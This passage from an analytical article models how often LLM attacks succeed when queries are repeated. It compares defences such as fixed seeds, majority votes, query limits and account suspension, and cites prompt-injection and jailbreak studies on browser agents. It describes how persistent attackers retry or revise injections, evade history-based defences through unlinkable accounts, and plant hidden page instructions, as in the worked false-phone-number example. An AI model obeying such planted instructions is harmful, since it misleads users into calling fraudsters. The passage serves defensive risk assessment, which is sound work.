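Broadwater concludes that the shorter test hid the difference, but extra replies do not tend to raise or lower an average, so they cannot explain a gap this large. The study scores a safe reply as 1, a reply that does not clearly refuse as 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent reply as 0. Scoring the verdicts on the 100 replies this way gives averages of about 0.88 and 0.92, well below those in the shorter test. Something other than the number of replies, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two tests.

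The definition of failure mattered at least as much as the number of replies:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also replies that do not clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent replies | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were nonsense, and most of Gemma's were replies that avoided the request without openly refusing it. An operator worried about harmful instructions should therefore multiply the figure in the first row by the number of queries that resemble the 90 test prompts, which came from a safety benchmark. Ordinary customers send few such requests, so 100,000 queries to a support chatbot would produce far fewer failures than the formula gives for that number.

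### Where prediction fails

Except for the expected number of failures, these predictions assume that queries are independent. Suppose that a service returns the same stored reply to ten identical queries sent close together. An input with a $p$ of 0.1 would then succeed at least once only 10% of the time, instead of the 65% predicted under independence. A Beta fit would make the problem worse, because each input would show either no successes or ten, and the fitted distribution would imply enormous differences between inputs. Spreading the repeats over several days and checking whether successes cluster in time can reveal such dependence. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can make the actual number fall much further from it.

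Inputs with a $p$ of exactly zero cause a different error. A Beta distribution gives every input some chance of success, so its any-of-$k$ rate always approaches 100% as $k$ grows. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share $\pi$ of inputs can never succeed and the rate levels off at $1-\pi$. However, $\pi$ is hard to estimate. In the Beta(0.2, 1.8) collection above, 29% of inputs have a $p$ below 0.001. If $p$ were zero for all of these inputs, the any-of-100 rate would fall by only half a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect. After a million queries, the original collection would reach 93%, while the altered one would have leveled off at 71%.

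For this reason, a successful check on existing data is only weak evidence that the curve will be accurate at 10,000 queries. A tester with 100 repeats of each input can run such a check by fitting the curve to the first 20, predicting the any-of-100 rate, and comparing the prediction with the rate counted from all 100. A large error shows that the curve is wrong.

A forecast for a large number of queries also has to stay accurate for as long as it takes to send them. Someone who sends 100 queries a day needs more than three months to send 10,000, and the provider may change the model in the meantime. In the earlier example, an update raised a jailbreak's success rate from 24 in 100 to 61 in 100 within five weeks. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row would have risen from about 0.08% to about 8%. Changing a setting can also change the rate. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS's failure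 rate fell from about 8% at a temperature of 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

The provider may also stop the attacker early. An input with a $p$ of 0.01 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 queries, but only an 18% chance if the provider blocks the account after 20.

Finally, the $p$ that the tester measured no longer applies if the attacker changes the input. If a fixed method generates the new wordings, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment, the tester can measure and extrapolate that method's success rate instead. An attacker who learns from each refusal may improve with every attempt, in which case a curve fitted to earlier attempts will underestimate the success rate. Jones and colleagues exclude such attackers from their forecasts, along with any change in the kinds of queries that users send.

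## Judging the threat when people query once or many times

If an input has a $p$ of 0.02, a person who sends it once has a 2% chance of getting a bad output. If 1,000 people each send it once, about 20 will get a bad output, and the chance that nobody does is about two in a billion. The risk from "one query" is therefore small if it means one query overall, but the service is almost certain to fail at least once if it means one query from each of many people.

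The number of readers can matter more than stability. A stable example with a $p$ of 0.97 produces about 970 bad outputs if it reaches 1,000 people, whereas an unstable one with a $p$ of 0.02 produces about 2,000 if it reaches 100,000. If each bad output does similar harm, an operator who ranks the examples by $p$ alone will fix the less harmful one first.

For one person or system, the risk depends on how many queries there are and what happens to the answers:

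| Situation | Rate that applies | p = 0.02 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks once and trusts the answer | One-query | 2% | 95% |
| A user asks twice and trusts only matching answers | All of 2, at most | 0.04% | 90% |
| A moderation system decides once, with no resubmission | One-query | 2% | 95% |
| An agent reads a poisoned page on 30 runs | Any of 30 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| An attacker retries up to 200 times and recognises success | Any of 200 | 98% | Almost 100% |

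### Users who ask once or regenerate

Stable examples are more dangerous to someone who asks once, because they have no second answer to compare. Regenerating the answer provides a partial check. If the first answer is wrong, the second will also be wrong with probability $p$, so a second query exposes the problem 70% of the time when $p$ is 0.3 but only 5% when $p$ is 0.95.

A user who regenerates an answer to check it will be misled by two wrong answers only if they match, and reasoning models make that more likely. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 answers to questions from five benchmarks. Two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Agreement can be weak evidence even without reasoning. In *When Self-Consistency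 Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the questions where the answers agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. Nobody had altered these questions, so the user cannot assume that agreement rules out either an attack or an ordinary mistake.

Some users who dislike an answer regenerate it until they get one they prefer. If the preferred answer is the wrong one, the any-of-$k$ rate applies and unstable examples become dangerous. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, treat a regenerate button as a way to draw 8 to 32 replies. A harmful reply with a 1% chance per draw has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 draws.

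### Moderation in one pass

A moderation system usually checks a post once and either publishes or blocks it. If the author cannot try again, the one-query rate is the chance that an altered post gets through, so stable examples matter more. But the author of a blocked post can often resubmit it, and the post stays up once it is published. An altered post with a $p$ of 0.3 will get through within four submissions 76% of the time.

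Resubmission helps only if the verdict can change, and sometimes it does. Hayase and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation API was non-deterministic. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0, and its verdict varied on 10 of the 50. Comparing answers is a different task from moderation, but verdicts on a borderline post could vary in the same way.

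Attacks that researchers find are often more stable than this. *JevOut* (2026) tested Jev, the system described earlier that picks from a list of options, by adding natural-looking context to redirect its choice. The researchers resubmitted 100 of their 312 successful inputs ten more times each. In 94 cases, the redirection recurred and the original input still produced the correct answer at least eight times in ten, so an attacker seldom needs to resubmit an input to a system like this.

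An operator can stop identical resubmissions by saving each verdict and reusing it for the same text. Sending low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer also helps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, found that one added sentence weakened Jev's verdict on 19 of the 79 harmful requests it had flagged. Seven of the 19 passed completely, all with low reported confidence, so this kind of review would have caught them. However, reviewers would have a lot of other work, because Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests.

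### Agents that return to the same page

An agent that checks a web page every day repeats the query for the attacker, so the any-of-$k$ rate applies, with $k$ equal to the number of runs. If a hidden instruction on the page works with probability $p = 0.01$ on each run, it has a 97% chance of working at least once in a year, yet the agent will probably pass any brief trial its owner gives it. A stable example does its damage on the first run and an unstable one later, when the owner may have stopped watching. If the damage is an email containing private files, later runs in which the agent ignores the instruction cannot undo it.

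Even a low published attack success rate can mean many successes when there are many attempts. Anthropic, describing tests of a browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, warned that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". A later Anthropic help page gives a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 against a set of known effective attacks. At 0.08%, a million visits to pages with such attacks would produce about 800 successes. One agent that visits the same page daily for a year would face a risk of at most about 25%. The risk could be much lower if most of the attacks never work and a few work often, because repeating an attack then adds little.

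The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a prompt injection success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, this strong result is still compatible with up to 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how much a protective instruction in the prompt helps against repeated attacks. A very small Qwen model summarised text that contained a planted command to use a tool. The most successful kind of attack worked on 50% of attempts without the instruction and 46% with it, which lowered the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. The 50% and 46% rates each come from only 24 samples, too few to detect a modest benefit, but even a real benefit of that size would do little to protect an agent that reads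 the page ten times. The study also found that repeated attempts were close to independent, which supports using the any-of-$k$ formula here.

### Attackers who can retry

An attacker who needs one forbidden answer can use an unstable example almost as well as a stable one. If each query has a success probability $p$ of 0.02, the attacker needs 50 queries on average, and 149 for a 95% chance of success. Monteuuis and colleagues call a prompt that works reliably "strictly more dangerous" than one that succeeds once by chance. This is true for an attacker who wants to pass the prompt on to others or can make only a few queries. For an attacker with time and a cheap API, the difference is mostly the cost of the extra queries.

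The any-of-$k$ rate also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Suppose 150 queries produce three correct forbidden answers and 147 failures, and 10% of the failures look convincing. The attacker then has about 18 convincing answers, including the three correct ones. An attacker who cannot check the content and picks one of these at random has a 17% chance of choosing a correct answer. Success is easy to recognise when a file arrives or a program runs, but hard to recognise when the answer is advice that the attacker lacks the expertise to judge.

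Most determined attackers will also change the input. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise each injection over as many as 64 attempts, the rates rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

Repetition alone could explain some of that increase. If a set of inputs has an average one-query success rate of 0.49%, sending each one 64 times can raise the rate to at most 27%. GPT-5.5 went from 0.49% to 65%, so the revisions must have made the injections stronger. The starting rate represents only about five successful tasks, but even doubling it would raise the limit only to 47%. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 2.05%, for which the limit is 73%, so 64 identical attempts might have produced its 31% without any revision.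 Sending the original injections 64 times would have shown whether repetition alone was enough.

### The Nag Factor

Researchers described the advantage of persistence in image recognition before most LLM evaluations accounted for it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied defences that add random noise to a picture before classifying it, which many designers thought made them harder to attack. They considered an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs only one wrong label. They called this advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

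Their argument compares a defence that draws new noise for every query with one that draws its noise once and reuses it. Let $p_i$ be the chance that new noise makes the classifier mislabel picture $i$. The reused noise came from the same random process, so it also has a chance $p_i$ of causing a mistake. After that single draw, however, the label for the picture never changes. Over $n$ pictures and $k$ attempts at each,

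$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the expected share of pictures that the randomised defence labels correctly every time. The right side is the expected share for the fixed defence, averaged over the noise it might have drawn, and does not depend on $k$. The two are equal when $k$ is 1, so fixing the noise gives no average advantage against someone who tries once.

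Lucas and colleagues state the inequality for each picture separately, but it holds only on average. Suppose that a picture is labelled correctly 90% of the time when the noise is redrawn for each query, but the fixed noise happens to fool the classifier. Randomness is better for that picture, because the fixed defence mislabels it on every query, while the randomised defence has a 59% chance of labelling it correctly five times in a row.

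The experiment used randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They shuffled the results into groups and counted the most common label in each group as one answer from the defence. From these answers they calculated the chance of a wrong answer for each picture. The fixed version of the defence used the same noise each time, so its answer for a given picture was always right or always wrong.

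As the number of attempts increased, the randomised version's accuracy fell below that of the fixed version, which stayed level. This happened at every group size tested, including the 100 copies that the defence's original designers used. The experiment used ordinary test pictures, so it measures the effect of repetition without deliberate alteration, much like sending a plain harmful request many times.

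Removing randomness could still weaken a defence against an attacker who designs an input for it, so Lucas and colleagues also attacked fixed versions of three defences. Two resisted attack about as well as the originals. The third, which adds noise to a picture and then uses another model to clean it, classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly in its random form and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the original, so this defence needed some randomness, but very little. A fixed pattern also invalidates the mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing, and an attacker who learns the pattern can in principle design a picture to defeat it.

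### Fixing the randomness of an LLM

A provider could apply the same idea by computing the random seed from the text of the request, so that identical requests get identical replies. The provider would also need a deterministic mode like those described earlier, and graphics processors of the same type. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests of such a system in which every output matched over 10,000 runs on one type of graphics processor, but a different type gave slightly different token scores.

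Repeating an identical request then achieves nothing, but rewording it produces a new seed and a new draw. If an attacker has ten wordings that would each succeed 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 89%, the same as for ten identical requests to an ordinary service.

Fixing the seed also changes how harm spreads across users. With new randomness for every query, an input with a $p$ of 0.02 affects about 20 of 1,000 readers. With a seed computed from the text, it has a 2% chance of affecting all 1,000 and otherwise affects nobody. The expected number is still 20, but every unstable example becomes either perfectly stable or harmless. Attackers who can test a text before publishing it will publish one that works. A text with a $p$ of 0.2 that passed this test would affect all of its readers, rather than the fifth it would affect with new randomness for every query.

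Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic services because attackers can reliably repeat an attack once someone has found it. They also argue that deterministic tests hide rare failures, but that is a reason to test under the deployed settings, not to deploy random settings.

A better compromise is to compute the seed from both the text and the user's account. A user who retried the same text would then always get the same reply, but different users would get separate draws, so an attacker's successful test would not guarantee success against anyone else. The regenerate button is still a problem because it needs a new seed to be useful, and each new seed gives an attacker another try.

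### Majority votes

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that typically generates three to five responses to each prompt and selects one according to safety and consistency. In the simplest version, an application asks the model for five independent verdicts and follows the majority. The attack then succeeds if at least three of the five are wrong:

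$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

| Success probability of one verdict | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.008% | Almost 0% |
| 0.20 | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 77% |

A vote almost eliminates rare failures but makes frequent ones more frequent. An attacker who can keep retrying will also beat the vote eventually. When $p$ is 0.2, the chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 95%.

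In Bahuguna's experiment on ordinary questions, taking a vote among 64 answers instead of using a single answer lowered the chance of being correct on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. An operator who looked only at the average would miss that voting had hurt on most questions. Voting also lowers the chance of a correct answer on stable adversarial examples.

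The last column of the table shows a stricter rule, which rejects a request unless all five verdicts approve it. This helps even when $p$ is 0.8, but it also rejects more harmless requests. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of them on one query, the stricter rule rejects almost 10%.

These calculations assume independent errors. If two checks each let an attack through with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both will let it through with probability

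$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two events each have a probability of 0.2, the probability that both happen is 4% when their correlation is zero and 13.6% when it is 0.6. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula to explain why adding safeguards may help less than operators expect. One of the seven safeguards it tested changes characters in four copies of a prompt and takes a vote, as SmoothLLM does. Against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, this safeguard lowered the success rate only from 74% to 65%. A separate model trained to classify harmful text lowered it to 3%, but a different attack succeeded against that model 19% of the time.

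Using different models can make their errors less similar. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked LLMs that grade other models' answers. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small Gemma model, but only 19.3% of the time against a vote of seven models from different families. The number of votes cannot explain this improvement, because seven independent judges as vulnerable as Gemma would have produced a wrong majority about 92% of the time. The gain must have come from models that resisted the attack better.

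### Query limits and suspensions

A limit on queries reduces $k$ and leaves $p$ unchanged. It works well against unstable examples, as in the earlier case of a provider that blocks an account after 20 queries. But if $p$ is 0.95, the first attempt will probably succeed, so the limit hardly matters. The limit also doesn't protect 1,000 readers who each query once.

Suspending accounts can be more effective because the attacker's own failures trigger it. Suppose that the provider detects each failed attempt with probability $d$ and closes the account immediately. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

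$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

Suppose an attacker repeats a prompt that succeeds with probability $p$ on each query, and the provider suspends the account at the first failure it detects. If $p$ is 0.02, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before suspension when the provider detects one failure in ten, and a 4% chance when it detects half. If $p$ is 0.95, the chance is 97% even when the provider detects half. False alarms limit how aggressively a provider can suspend accounts, since a person who rephrases an innocent question after a refusal may look like an attacker.

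Both measures depend on linking queries to a person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that defences based on a user's history weaken when the provider cannot link accounts and attackers can retry blocked requests. Providers' terms may address this problem. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) checked the terms of many services for rules on multiple accounts and on getting round usage limits. Providers still have to detect violations, however. Limits also slow authorised testers. Selvi advises clients to agree in advance how many connections a security tester may use, because a less deterministic model takes longer to test thoroughly.

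### A worked assessment

A browser assistant has a button that summarises the current page, and every user who clicks it sends the same request. Someone has hidden an instruction on a company's help page, telling the assistant to include a false telephone number in its summary. The figures that follow are invented.

The tester sends the poisoned page 200 times under the deployed settings, and a program finds the false number in 6 of the summaries. The tester reads those six and confirms that each presents the number as genuine. The number never appears in 200 summaries of the clean page. If the hidden instruction had no effect, all six successes would fall on the poisoned page only about 1.5% of the time, so the instruction probably has an effect. The estimate of $p$ is 3% (95% interval 1.1% to 6.4%), which makes the page an unstable adversarial example.

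About 50,000 people summarise this page each month, most of them once. A few customers return every week, or 12 times in three months.

| Value of p | Risk in one visit | Risk of at least one success in 12 visits | Expected successes in 50,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (low end) | 1.1% | 12% | 550 |
| 3.0% (estimate) | 3.0% | 31% | 1,500 |
| 6.4% (high end) | 6.4% | 55% | 3,200 |

If $p$ were exactly 3%, chance would rarely move the monthly total by more than about 80 people, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of repeats. With 2,000 repeats and 60 successes, the interval would narrow to 2.3% to 3.8%, or about 1,150 to 1,900 people a month. The operator needs that precision only if it would change the decision. It would not here, because even 550 people calling a fraudster each month is too many.

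A query limit would do nothing here, since most users click once. Computing the seed from the text would leave a 3% chance that all 50,000 people see the false number. If the assistant instead generated five summaries and showed a telephone number only if it appeared in at least three, the expected number of people who see the false one would fall to about 13, or 120 at the high end of the interval, assuming the errors are independent. This would take about five times as much computing.

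Removing the page is cheaper, but the operator first has to learn about it. If one victim in 20 complains and the operator acts after ten complaints, about 200 people will have seen the false number over roughly 6,700 visits. An engineer who opens the page after the first complaint and clicks the button once has a 97% chance of getting a normal summary.
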